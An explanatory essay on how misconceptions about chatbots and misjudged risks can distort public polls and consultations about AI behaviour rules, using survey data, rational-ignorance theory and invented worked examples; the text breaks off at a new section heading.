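# Risk Perception and Factual Misunderstanding as Sources of Error in Public Input on AI Behaviour

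## What counts as an error in public input about AI behaviour?

Public input on AI behaviour means the views that developers, governments and other bodies collect from ordinary people, by poll, panel or consultation, to inform rules for how AI systems behave. These rules state what a system should do, refuse or disclose in a kind of situation. For example, a rule might require a chatbot to say that it is not a person, or forbid it to explain how to make a weapon.

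In one current example, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank possible chatbot answers. Another is *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a consultation by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that covered chatbots as well as social media. After it closed, the government announced that chatbot services would no longer be able to offer children sexual role-play features.

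Few of the people who give input have studied AI. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) count this among the standing difficulties of democratic participation, because people have limited time to do the research and acquire the technical knowledge that an informed preference needs. When the public and the experts want different rules, ignorance is sometimes the reason. Judging when it is takes some knowledge of what happens inside a chatbot, since many preferences about chatbots rest on beliefs about how they work.

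### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose a user types: can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?

Much of what shapes a chatbot's reply happens months earlier, during training. The core of a chatbot is a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and then train further to act as an assistant. The model's behaviour depends on a vast set of internal numbers, called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly each time the model makes a wrong prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

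The assistant's manner comes from fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the same weights. Developers show the model examples of good replies. They also have people compare pairs of replies, then train the model towards the kind that people preferred. A habit of telling users to check with a pharmacist would typically come from this stage. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning rewrites the numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skill, so it is not a removable cover over a neutral core. Once training ends, an ordinary conversation does not change the weights.

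Users always reach a model through a larger system. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. When the user asks the ibuprofen question, that software assembles one long text, called the context. It begins with the system prompt, which contains written instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. The earlier messages come next, then possibly some stored notes about the user, and the new question. The model can draw only on its weights and this context. If the product includes a search tool, the model can produce a search request; the software then runs the search and adds the results to the context.

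The model uses the context to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For example, it might give "check" 70%, "avoid" 20% and everything else 10%. The software then picks one token, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. It nearly always picks the most likely token on a cautious setting but picks others more often on a looser one, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Many recent systems also generate intermediate reasoning before the answer that the user sees. Separate filters may check the incoming question or the outgoing answer and block either.

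A developer who wanted to stop a chatbot from discussing medicines could therefore use fine-tuning, the system prompt, a filter or a combination of these. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that declines to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Part of that behaviour comes from the model's weights and part from filters in the official app, which can interrupt or overwrite an answer. Because the developer published the weights, outside groups have since retrained or edited the model to answer, while largely preserving its other abilities.

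### Four things that people call error

Someone might want chatbots to refuse medical questions because she thinks they copy their replies from internet forums. Her preference depends on a factual premise, which is a belief about how an AI system works or what it causes. If the premise is false, her preference rests on an error, even if a different reason would justify it.

Marking premises true or false takes care because most informal explanations of chatbots, or folk theories, are partly right. Lin's test allows for this by counting a claim as a misconception when it blurs a real distinction and invites a mistaken inference about the particular system. "The chatbot looks the answer up" is wrong about a model that answers from its weights alone, but roughly right about a product that has just run a web search. OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases", which is a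 fair summary of how training works, though the company has a commercial interest in what people think happens to the text it uses. Lin also accepts that models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, so the belief that chatbots copy is wrong about most answers but right about some.

A person can understand how an AI system works and still misjudge how often it causes harm, or how severe the harm is. She may think that one in ten of its answers about medicine puts someone in hospital, or that none ever does. We can call such an estimate an error only if we have a better figure to compare it with, and often we don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes robust evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while the evidence for others consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Where nobody has measured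 the rate of harm, a layperson's guess can differ from experts' guesses, but nobody can show that it is wrong.

The right figure also depends on the product. Lin cites a test in which retrieved documents improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 32.6% to 49.0%. Somebody who formed an impression of chatbots from a version without search may have judged that version fairly accurately.

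Fears about the future are even harder to classify as errors. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 56% worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of the worried respondents said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of the unworried. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly anticipatory. That seems a fair reading, but it does not make the fear mistaken. People can foresee a harm that has not reached them or worry on behalf of their children, and the unworried people who would feel disruption might be the ones misjudging their position.

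Some survey answers are non-attitudes, meaning that they come from people who had no view on the matter before the interviewer asked. Whoever reads such an answer as a preference is mainly responsible for the error. The crudest cases are easy to spot in free text. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes an online survey that asked Americans what politicians should know about their situation. The researchers sorted the replies into categories that included gibberish, apparent product reviews ("Excellent quality"), probable AI output and non sequiturs such as "Pizza".

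The number of respondents who look suspect depends heavily on the check. Of the 11,114 people in that sample, 9,151 passed the trap questions, 5,745 passed an automated screening, and 3,977 matched a record in the voter file. These checks target careless and bogus respondents, and do little to detect a sincere person who ticks "somewhat support" for a rule he has never considered, because his answer looks the same as a considered one.

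The remaining case is a value that experts do not share. Someone may understand how a chatbot works, accept the best available estimate of harm, think it over and still want a stricter rule than a panel of doctors would write, because she gives more weight to one poisoning than they do. Another equally informed person may want a looser rule because he thinks adults are entitled to ask anything about their own bodies. These are value judgements about how much an outcome matters or how to weigh it against others. A pharmacologist knows more than either of them about how drugs interact, but that knowledge does not determine how many people should be inconvenienced to prevent one injury.

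A gap between what the public wants and what experts want is not in itself evidence of public error. It can be evidence of error only if it involves a false premise, a misjudged harm or a missing opinion. Values may also be wrong, as many philosophers think, and a person's values can contradict one another, but neither point makes the experts' values the standard for judging the public's.

### A model of belief and weight

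A little arithmetic helps to keep beliefs and values apart. Suppose that a person supports a restriction when

p × H > B

where p is the probability, as the person believes it to be, that the behaviour will cause harm; H is the weight that the person gives to that harm; and B is the weight given to the benefit that the restriction would take away. Evidence can show that p is wrong. H and B express, for the most part, what the person cares about.

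A rule that chatbots must refuse all questions about medicines would affect a lot of people. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, an article on a Pew survey, reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots and lists medical advice among the popular uses. Every number in this example from here on is invented. Losing one useful answer has a weight of 1, so B = 1 for everybody, and p is the chance that a single answer leads to serious harm.

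Ruth and Tom have the same values, and both regard one serious harm as being as bad as losing 10,000 useful answers. Ruth believes one answer in 2,000 does such harm, so her p × H is 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5. Because this exceeds 1, she supports the rule. Tom believes the chance is one in 50,000, so his p × H is 0.2 and he opposes the rule.

Joan and Pete agree on the facts, since both put the chance of a serious harm at one in 20,000. Joan gives that harm a weight of 100,000, which comes to 5 when multiplied by the chance, and she supports the rule. Pete gives it a weight of 4,000, which comes to 0.2, and he opposes the rule.

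| Person (all figures invented) | Believed chance of serious harm | Weight of that harm | p × H | View of the rule | View if all accept a chance of 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 | Supports | Opposes (0.2) |
| Tom | 1 in 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 | Opposes | Opposes (0.2) |
| Joan | 1 in 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 | Supports | Supports (2) |
| Pete | 1 in 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.2 | Opposes | Opposes (0.08) |

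A poll would record two people for the rule and two against, and it would not distinguish Ruth from Joan. Both overestimated the chance, but only Ruth's support depended on the overestimate. If a good study put the chance at one in 50,000, Ruth would change sides and Joan would not.

Each person's tipping point is B divided by H. For Ruth and Tom it is a chance of one in 10,000, for Joan one in 100,000 and for Pete one in 4,000. If the true chance were higher than one in 4,000, all four would support the rule once they knew it. If it were lower than one in 100,000, all four would oppose it. Their different values would lead them to different positions only if the chance were between those figures. So people can disagree about values and still agree on a rule, if the true chance is high or low enough.

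False premises usually affect p. Ruth may have arrived at one in 2,000 because she thinks the chatbot has never processed a medical text. But B can also depend on factual beliefs. A man who lives two hours from the nearest pharmacy might give a useful answer a weight of 6, and with Ruth's other numbers he would oppose the rule she supports. Their disagreement comes from different circumstances and values. Someone else might set B close to zero because he thinks chatbots are nearly always wrong about medicines, which is a factual claim that could be tested.

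Another complication is that p should measure only the harm that the rule would prevent, which few polls ask people to consider. Some of the people whom a chatbot turns away will take the tablets anyway, or follow worse advice from elsewhere. If nine in ten of the harms that Ruth fears would happen regardless, her effective chance falls to one in 20,000 and her result to 0.5, so she should oppose the rule.

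The inequality does not require people to do this multiplication in their heads, and it leaves out those who refuse to make trade-offs. A respondent who holds that a machine should never advise a sick person, whatever the results, would not change her mind at any value of p. Others give extra weight to catastrophic harms and harms the victims did not choose, and researchers disagree about whether that is a bias in judging p or a legitimate part of H.

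Public input exercises often record people's overall judgement but not how likely they think the harms and benefits are or how much weight they give them. DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) includes a question close to the inequality, though about social media and being online rather than chatbots. It asked whether the benefits for children outweigh the risks or the other way around. Of the 20,538 people who answered it in the full consultation, 52% said that the risks strongly outweigh the benefits. Among the parents, 72% did. Parents may think harm is more likely, or they may give it more weight because the children are theirs, and we can't tell which from the answers. The results also don't measure national opinion because, as DSIT warns, the respondents chose to take part.

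The same consultation asked narrower questions about chatbots. According to *The “world’s most ambitious” consultation on social media?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, one was which features are most risky for children and another was whether chatbots should have a minimum age at all. The first is largely a question of fact, but the second also depends on values, so two people could give the same answer to the first and opposite answers to the second without either being mistaken.

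In other exercises, respondents may not consider one term of the inequality at all. OpenAI lists as a limitation of its own study that participants judged behaviours in isolation, for example ranking answers on erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. A participant who favours the more permissive answer may care about children as much as anyone but not have thought about them while ranking.

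## Why might people stay uninformed about AI, and do their errors cancel out?

Ruth, who put the chance of serious harm from a chatbot's answer about medicines at one in 2,000, could spend a weekend checking that figure, but she would gain little. She is one respondent among many, and the rule will probably be the same whatever she says. Economists call it rational ignorance when someone stays uninformed because learning takes more effort than one person's influence on the outcome is worth.

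### The cost of finding out

The idea comes from the economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*. He starts from the rule that information is worth acquiring only while its expected return exceeds its cost. A voter who picks the right party gains from her choice only if her vote decides the election. Downs argues in words, but in symbols she has a reason to learn when

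d × G > C

where d is the chance that her vote is decisive, G is what the better outcome is worth to her, and C is the cost of learning, most of which is time. In Cato Unbound's *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013), the law professor Ilya Somin puts d at about one in 60 million for an American presidential election. Even if the better president were worth $100,000 to her, d × G would be less than a fifth of a cent.

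Downs's voter still picks up some information without effort, which Downs calls "free" information, from small talk, the car radio and the newspaper at the barber's.

Polls about AI involve far fewer people than elections, so d can be much larger. Suppose for now that a developer will adopt the majority answer in a poll of 1,000 people on whether chatbots should refuse medical questions, and will toss a coin if there is a tie. A respondent's answer then has about a 2.5% chance of deciding the result if each of the other 999 is equally likely to say yes or no. On a panel of 100, the chance is about 8%. These figures assume that opinion is evenly divided. If each of the others has a 60% chance of saying yes, the respondent's chance of deciding the result falls to about 1% on the panel and to one in 28 billion in the poll.

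The developer may also ignore the result. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, the developer follows such a poll one time in ten, and the better rule is worth £200 to a respondent. Her expected return from learning is at most 0.025 × 0.1 × £200, or 50p. If the developer follows a panel half the time, her expected return from learning as a panel member is 0.08 × 0.5 × £200, or £8, which is still too little to compensate her for a weekend of reading.

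A panel probably makes more difference to C. If the organisers pay members for their time and bring experts to them, members need little more than attention to learn, and they may persuade other members with what they learn. Somin argues elsewhere that deliberative democracy needs more knowledge and rationality than even better-informed voters would have. That is a serious objection to expecting a whole electorate to deliberate, but a weaker one to asking 100 people to do so for a few weekends.

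Downs accepted that some people do inform themselves. They may enjoy it, expect a close election, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. He thought the people best able to lobby on a policy were those whose income depends on it, which gives producers an advantage over consumers. In an open consultation on chatbots, people who build or sell them may therefore send some of the best-informed replies.

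Some critics doubt that people choose to be ignorant. In a dispute with Somin, recounted in Law & Liberty's *Somin and Friedman on Voter Ignorance*, the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman points out that 70% of voters call their own vote "really important". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they neglect politics because one vote makes no difference. He thinks they wrongly believe they already know enough. The philosopher Adam Gibbons replies in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical* that both kinds of ignorance exist, and that people can respond to incentives without realising it.

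Unwitting ignorance seems especially likely with AI, since a person who has never heard of a system prompt can't decide that reading about one isn't worth the effort. Gibbons thinks that whether incentives would help such a person depends more on how complex the information is than on which kind of ignorance the person has.

Some of what ordinary surveys record as ignorance is haste or lack of effort. Prior and Lupia, in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, asked more than 1,200 Americans factual questions about politics. There were 14 questions, according to the politics site Good Authority, and the control group had one minute for each. A second group had the same time limit but earned a dollar for each correct answer, and a third had 24 hours for the whole set. Pay and extra time raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%, so someone who would otherwise have got six right might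 get about seven.

### Beliefs that cost nothing

In Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters are often confident about subjects they have barely studied, lean towards the same mistakes and get angry when contradicted. He offers this as an objection to rational ignorance, which ought to leave people with no opinion or a tentative one. His stronger claim, which he calls rational irrationality, is that people find some beliefs more appealing than others and indulge them when doing so does them no harm.

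Caplan's book of the same title defines the price of a false belief as what the believer loses by acting on it. Someone who is wrong about the price of oranges buys too many or too few. Someone who is wrong about a policy can expect to lose only d × G, which in a national election is practically nothing. In his account, people believe what feels best, without first working out the truth and rejecting it. They think harder when they stand to lose something by being wrong, and he says an offer to bet often has this effect.

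He applies the argument to polls as well. Politicians do act on polls, but any one answer is unlikely to change their decisions, so respondents have about as little incentive to think seriously as voters do. For example, a translator who would like to believe that chatbots produce nonsense can say so in a poll without losing anything, but if she underestimates them when bidding against a rival who uses one, she could lose the contract.

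There is some evidence that money changes people's answers as Caplan expects. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded* describes a study by John Bullock and colleagues in which paying people for correct answers greatly reduced both ignorance and partisan bias. But the results fit equally well with the explanation that partisans already knew some of the facts and, when unpaid, gave answers that favoured their side.

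Another economist, Tyler Cowen, asks why voters are not far more irrational than they are. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Myth of the Rational Academic*, he notes that many people believe in astrology, yet few demand that their leaders turn to superstition. Caplan's theory must therefore explain which false beliefs attract people. This is particularly difficult with AI, because a belief that chatbots are dangerous is not obviously pleasant to hold, although Caplan allows that people may like a belief because it is exciting.

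Somin's version needs fewer assumptions about psychology. He accepts Caplan's idea for what he calls political fans, who follow politics the way others follow a sport and overvalue whatever supports their side. But he thinks widespread ignorance would do harm even if everyone reasoned well about the little they knew. On this account, people can be wrong about chatbots simply because they have heard little about them.

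### Two polls of 1,000 people

People's ignorance need not distort a poll's result if their mistakes fall evenly on both sides. Caplan describes this argument, the "miracle of aggregation", before arguing against it. If 99% of voters choose at random between two candidates, their votes split about evenly and the informed 1% decide the result. Something similar happens in practice. When 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was off by one pound, and the most popular answer among studio audiences on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* was correct 91% of the time.

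We can test the argument by imagining that we ask 1,000 people whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot changes the model's weights. They must answer yes or no, and the correct answer is no.

In the first case, 100 people know the answer and 900 guess. About 450 of the guessers will be right, which makes 550 correct answers, or 55%. The number of correct guesses varies from poll to poll, typically by about 15 either way. The right answer loses its majority only if 400 or fewer guessers are right, which has about a one in 2,000 chance.

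In the second case, 100 people know and 450 guess. People learn from their conversations, so the other 450 share the misconception that a chatbot does too. Only 30% of this group get the answer right, for some other reason. In total, 460 people, or 46%, now answer correctly, so the majority is wrong.

| Group (all figures invented) | First case: people | First case: expected right | Second case: people | Second case: expected right |
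|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Guess | 900 | 450 | 450 | 225 |
| Share a misconception | 0 | 0 | 450 | 135 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 | 460 |

The same number of people know the answer in both polls. In the second, the right answer would win a majority only about once in 400 attempts. A bigger sample would make that even less likely, because it reduces the random error but not the shared error. With these figures, the majority answer is wrong once more than a quarter of respondents hold the misconception.

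The argument that errors cancel out depends on people making their mistakes independently, and there is good evidence that they often don't. Caplan's essay cites a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest areas of the federal budget and 14% named Social Security, although the federal accounts show that Social Security is much larger.

Caplan relies more heavily on a comparison of 1,510 members of the public with 250 economists, which he describes in his lecture notes, *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*. For example, 47% of the public thought that "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80% of the economists thought it was no reason at all. This evidence is weaker because it treats the experts' opinions as correct. However, most of the gap remained after he adjusted for differences in income,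 job security and ideology.

The "free" information that Downs described is a likely source of shared error about AI, because many people see the same headlines, films and advertisements. If the phrase "machine learning" leads one person to think that a chatbot learns from talking to her, it may well lead thousands of others to think the same.

Random error can mislead even when it doesn't change which side wins. In the first case, everyone who knew the answer agreed, yet the poll would show the public split 55 to 45. If the question is what the rule should be, random guesses would cancel out and leave the decision to the informed minority, whose values may not be typical. If the 10% who know how chatbots work are mostly software engineers, the result will reflect the engineers' preferences. Researchers who simulate informed opinion try to avoid this by comparing informed and uninformed people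 of similar backgrounds.

### Cues

People can also reach a sensible answer without knowing much by relying on a substitute for knowledge. The political scientists Samuel Popkin and, later, Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued that voters can do this by taking cues from parties, opinion leaders and the press. Gibbons accepts that cues sometimes help but argues that people need time and knowledge to work out which ones are reliable, so relying on cues still takes much of the effort it was meant to save. Somin adds that people often choose opinion leaders because those leaders are entertaining. Voters who judge a government by results can also go wrong, as when they punish incumbents for droughts or shark attacks.

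The party label is the most important cue in elections. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?* describes a laboratory experiment in which Jacob Meyer and Lucas Rentschler removed the label. Some voters then tried to learn more, and compulsory voting encouraged this only when information was cheap compared with the cost of voting.

A party label gives little guidance on a narrow behaviour rule, such as whether a chatbot should reveal its system prompt. Other cues include developers' explanations of their products, but developers have a commercial interest in how people see them. Independent experts also publish assessments, but a respondent has to know that these exist and whom to trust. A pharmacist can say how bad a drug interaction would be but may not know how often chatbots miss one. The fluency of an answer is probably the easiest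 cue to notice and among the worst, because a model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

According to the theory that Somin criticises, the most useful opinion leader shares the follower's values but knows more. Such a person may be hard to find for AI, since many of the people who know most about a particular chatbot work for the company that sells it.

### Does using a chatbot give people a reason to learn?

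A chatbot user has a personal reason to become informed that a voter lacks, because she bears the harm if she trusts a bad answer about, say, her medication. Somin observes that most people probably put more effort into their last choice of car or television than into their last choice of president, because they alone decide what they buy. Someone deciding which chatbot to use, or whether to rely on it, is in much the same position as the television buyer.

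This does weaken Downs's argument, but mainly for what a user needs to know for her own purposes. She may learn which product writes the best letters, how to phrase a request and which subjects it keeps getting wrong. She has much less reason to find out whether a refusal comes from fine-tuning or a filter, or how often the same product harms people unlike her. As Caplan says of errors in general, a mistake can do great damage and still hardly affect the person who makes it if the harm falls on strangers. An adult who uses a chatbot only for work loses nothing by misjudging its effect on lonely teenagers, yet a poll may ask him what rule should apply to them.

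Users also learn more from experience about some chatbot failures than others. Someone who asks for a recipe finds out whether it was any good when they eat the meal, but someone who asks about a drug interaction may take the tablets, feel fine and never discover that the answer was wrong. This may partly explain why regular users are no better informed than other people about how chatbots work.

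## What do people believe happens when a chatbot answers?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. Mishra (2026), an education researcher who analysed the public dataset in *How do people think AI works?*, reports that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the answer that counts as correct, that the system guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

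Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% the database. Respondents did better on a separate question about how AI learns to write, which 39% of the whole sample got right by saying that it read huge amounts of text. So at least 11% of the sample were right about how AI learns but wrong about how it answers. Some of them probably assume that a chatbot searches that text whenever someone asks it a question.

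### Guesses that look like beliefs

A similar question two years earlier produced very different results. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 127 Internet Topline* (2023) reports a May 2023 survey that asked 5,101 US adults how large language models come up with answers. "Not sure" was an option, and 53% chose it. Only 9% thought that the models search the internet and summarise the top results, while 32% correctly said that they use word patterns learned earlier from internet text.

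Belief in some kind of lookup may really have grown between the two surveys, since many more people have now tried a chatbot. But the four Searchlight answers add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents could not say they were unsure. If so, those who were unsure had to guess, and their guesses were counted as beliefs.

We can roughly limit how many respondents were guessing. If people who didn't know the answer chose evenly among all four options, a quarter of them would have picked the human writer. Only 6% of respondents picked it, so at most 24% could have been guessing, and at least 39% would really believe the database answer. However, many guessers would have ruled out the human writer as absurd. If they chose evenly among the other three options, up to 63% of respondents could have been guessing, and as few as 24% might really believe the database answer. Heavy guessing is quite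 plausible, since 53% of Pew's respondents were not sure.

The wording probably mattered too. If Pew's unsure respondents had split their guesses evenly among the options, about 45% of the sample would have been right, well above the 28% in the Searchlight survey. Pew's correct option includes the phrase "text pulled from the internet", which may attract people who think chatbots search the internet. Searchlight's correct option uses the word "guessing", and people who get good answers from ChatGPT may not recognise what it does as guessing.

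Some of the options have also become more accurate since 2023, because many chatbots can now search the web.

| What the system does | Share choosing it | How accurate the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% (Mishra) | Half right if the product has searched, though the model still writes a new answer; false if it answers from its weights alone |
| Guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% (Mishra) | True but incomplete |
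| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% (Mishra) | False as an account of how a language model produces text |
| Passes on answers that a person writes | 6% (Mishra) | Plainly false |
| Uses word patterns learned from internet text | 32% (Pew Research Center) | True but incomplete |
| Searches the internet and summarises the top results | 9% (Pew Research Center) | False of ChatGPT as most people used it in May 2023; roughly right when a product has searched |
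| Plugs keywords into a prewritten response | 4% (Pew Research Center) | False |
| Randomly rearranges keywords from the question | 3% (Pew Research Center) | False, though sampling does involve chance |

A person who has watched a chatbot search the web and list its sources might reject "guessing" as a poor summary, and her answer would count as wrong in the Searchlight survey. The 72% who Mishra says got the question wrong therefore include some people with a fair idea of the product they use.

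Other surveys measure knowledge related to how chatbots work, but do not test it directly. In April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% knew, and 48% were not sure. The share who knew was 60% among Generation Z and 18% among Baby Boomers. Daily users did only slightly better than the general population, at 41%. The question tests vocabulary, and someone could answer it correctly while believing that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

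British figures mostly measure how much people think they know. In DSIT's (2026) survey of 30,698 UK adults, 84% of those aged 16 to 19 said they knew "a lot" or "a fair amount" about AI, compared with 9% of those aged 85 or over. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, found a similar age pattern in the United States, where college graduates were also more likely to claim a working knowledge. More educated people also did better on Pew's test. IT Brew's *Americans are familiar with business of tech, less so with security* (2023) reports that 49% of college graduates answered the language-model question correctly, against 17% of people with a high-school education or less. Some of that gap may reflect graduates' greater willingness to guess.

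### What follows from believing in a database

People have good reason to associate chatbots with search. About four in ten US adults use them to look for information (Pew Research Center, 2026). AIDAQ's *Internet search is changing* reports a German telephone survey of 1,156 people, in which half of internet users said they at least occasionally use an AI chat tool instead of a search engine. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, calls these tools "GenAI search" in *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025) to distinguish them from search engines that return a ranked list of links.

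Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but databases contain mistakes too, and most people know that chatbots make mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% said that generative AI does so at least sometimes.

British attitudes also suggest that people don't see a chatbot as just another search engine. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) found that between 63% and 70% of 2,002 adults, depending on the topic, trusted the accuracy of chatbot information at least somewhat. On most topics, however, people trusted online search more, which would be hard to explain if they thought the two worked in the same way.

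The database belief may have more effect on the remedies people want. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, and someone demands a rule that the company correct the entry within a day. If the answer came from a web page the chatbot retrieved, the company could block that page. But if it came from the model's weights, there is no single entry to correct. The company could retrain the model or add a filter, and would then have to test differently worded questions, because the fix may not work for all of them.

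A person who thinks every answer already exists in a database might also see no need for a useful rule requiring a chatbot to admit when it has found no source.

### Autocomplete, averages and minds

A survey question can detect only the misconceptions its writer thought to include. Lin instead starts from how the systems work and identifies six misconceptions that arise when people confuse different parts of them. The list does not show how many people hold each one. The mistakes are not confined to laypeople, since Lin finds five of the six in the AI policies of scientific publishers and psychology associations. The mistaken rules below are invented examples of where each misconception could lead.

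One of the six ideas is that a chatbot is "just autocomplete". A language model does predict one token at a time, but software can carry out the commands the model produces. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which gave a model access to genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Somebody who thinks chatbots can only produce text might see no need for a rule requiring chatbots to ask permission before spending money. Few Americans seem to make this mistake about shopping. In YouGov's survey, 56% said they would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% wanted to approve every purchase.

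Thinking only about the model also makes it easy to overlook how people use it. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the AI combined the two assessments, and accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. A rule that only allowed or banned GPT-4 in diagnosis would not cover the procedure that improved accuracy.

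Another misconception is that chatbots can only produce "the average of the internet". Pretraining teaches a model which continuations are common, but it also teaches rarer ones. Lin attributes bland answers mostly to product choices, such as cautious sampling and fine-tuning that favours generic phrasing. Someone who thinks blandness is inevitable might see no point in a rule requiring chatbots to present several views on a disputed question.

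PaperQA2, a system that retrieves and reads whole scientific papers, achieved 85.2% precision on questions about the research literature, compared with 73.8% for experts with PhD-level training who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. Someone unaware of such results might want to ban chatbots from answering specialist questions, believing that their answers are an average of web pages and can't match an expert's.

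People also make two opposite mistakes about whether a chatbot thinks. Some take fluent writing as a sign of human-like beliefs and intentions, while others assume that a system without a human mind can't do anything difficult. Lin thinks current models can do many tasks well without a human-like mind. Someone who makes the first mistake might want to hold the chatbot itself responsible for bad advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal rejected that idea and held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation. Someone who makes the second mistake might see no need to stop a chatbot from helping with weapons, because they believe it doesn't understand chemistry.

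### Does a chatbot remember what people tell it?

Some people think a chatbot learns from everything they tell it, and others think it forgets everything when the conversation ends. Lin argues that both groups are confusing different places where a system can hold information. These include the model's fixed weights, the context of the current conversation, and logs, user profiles and saved notes outside the model. The software can insert material from those logs, profiles and notes into a later conversation.

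In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of participants thought that a chatbot's memory lasts only for a single conversation. Others thought it was an extension of the training data, and many admitted that they didn't understand it. Some users start a new chat to "reset" a model that is stuck on a flawed instruction. This clears the context but does not delete notes saved to memory.

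ChatGPT's memory feature makes notes about users and keeps them between conversations. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of around 180,000 conversations, earlier audits suggest that the system creates the vast majority of these notes in the background, without users knowing at the time. One note reproduced in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) records that the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they lack money and have limited access to doctors.

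A user who thinks a new chat erases everything might see no need to require a chatbot to ask before saving health information. She would be underestimating p, the chance of harm, because she doesn't know the software can keep what she said.

Programmers sometimes make the opposite mistake. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who had forgotten an earlier system message and asked the model to repeat it. The model replied that it retains nothing between interactions. That was a fair correction for a product without stored memory, but the same request might succeed in a product that has it.

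Someone who believes that a chatbot learns from every conversation might fear that it will repeat gossip to the next user, and so demand a ban on discussing any named person. The ban would prevent little of that harm, because an ordinary conversation does not change the model's weights. However, a company may log the conversation and use it to train a later model. A rule about how companies store and reuse logs would address that risk and still let people ask for advice about their relatives.

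The same distinction applies to deletion rules. One British man told the security company F-Secure (2026) that he wanted a "one-click way to delete my entire history". A company can offer this for its logs and saved notes. If it has already trained a model on his conversations, deleting the records will not remove what the model learned from them, so a rule that promised complete deletion would overstate what deleting records can do.

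Lin also criticises the American Psychological Association for warning authors that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to what they enter. That seems harsh, since a company that runs an online chatbot normally receives what people type. The criticism matters more when the warning becomes a general ban. Entering patient data into a model that a hospital runs on its own computers without keeping logs carries a different risk from entering it into a public chatbot, but a rule against entering patient data into "AI" would forbid both.

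### Does a chatbot copy its answers?

According to Lin, most chatbot answers recombine patterns from many sources. When a chatbot does copy its training text, it is especially likely to copy standard wording or a famous passage.

A person who thinks that chatbots copy their answers from documents might demand that every answer name its source. The developer can comply by listing any web pages the software retrieved, but when the model has answered from its weights, there is usually no single document to name. A model that has to give a reference anyway may invent one. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a court filing cited cases that AI had invented. A more realistic rule would require a chatbot to link to its sources when it has searched and to tell the user when it hasn't.

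Most answers are original combinations, but someone still needs to check for copying, because even rare copying can do harm if the passage contains someone's medical history or most of a chapter from a novel. Lin recommends testing for copying in sensitive areas, choosing training data carefully and adding filters where necessary.

In their publishing rules, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science warn authors that a model may reproduce substantial text from other sources. Lin agrees that this can happen but thinks close paraphrase and borrowed arguments are more common, although the paper gives no figures for either. An author could find no matching sentences with a plagiarism checker and still have taken someone else's argument without credit.

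None of this determines whether developers should need permission to train on a book. A novelist may object to a company using her work even if the model never reproduces a sentence of it. Her objection concerns what the company owes her, so correcting a false belief about copying would not answer it.

### Is fine-tuning a filter that developers could remove?

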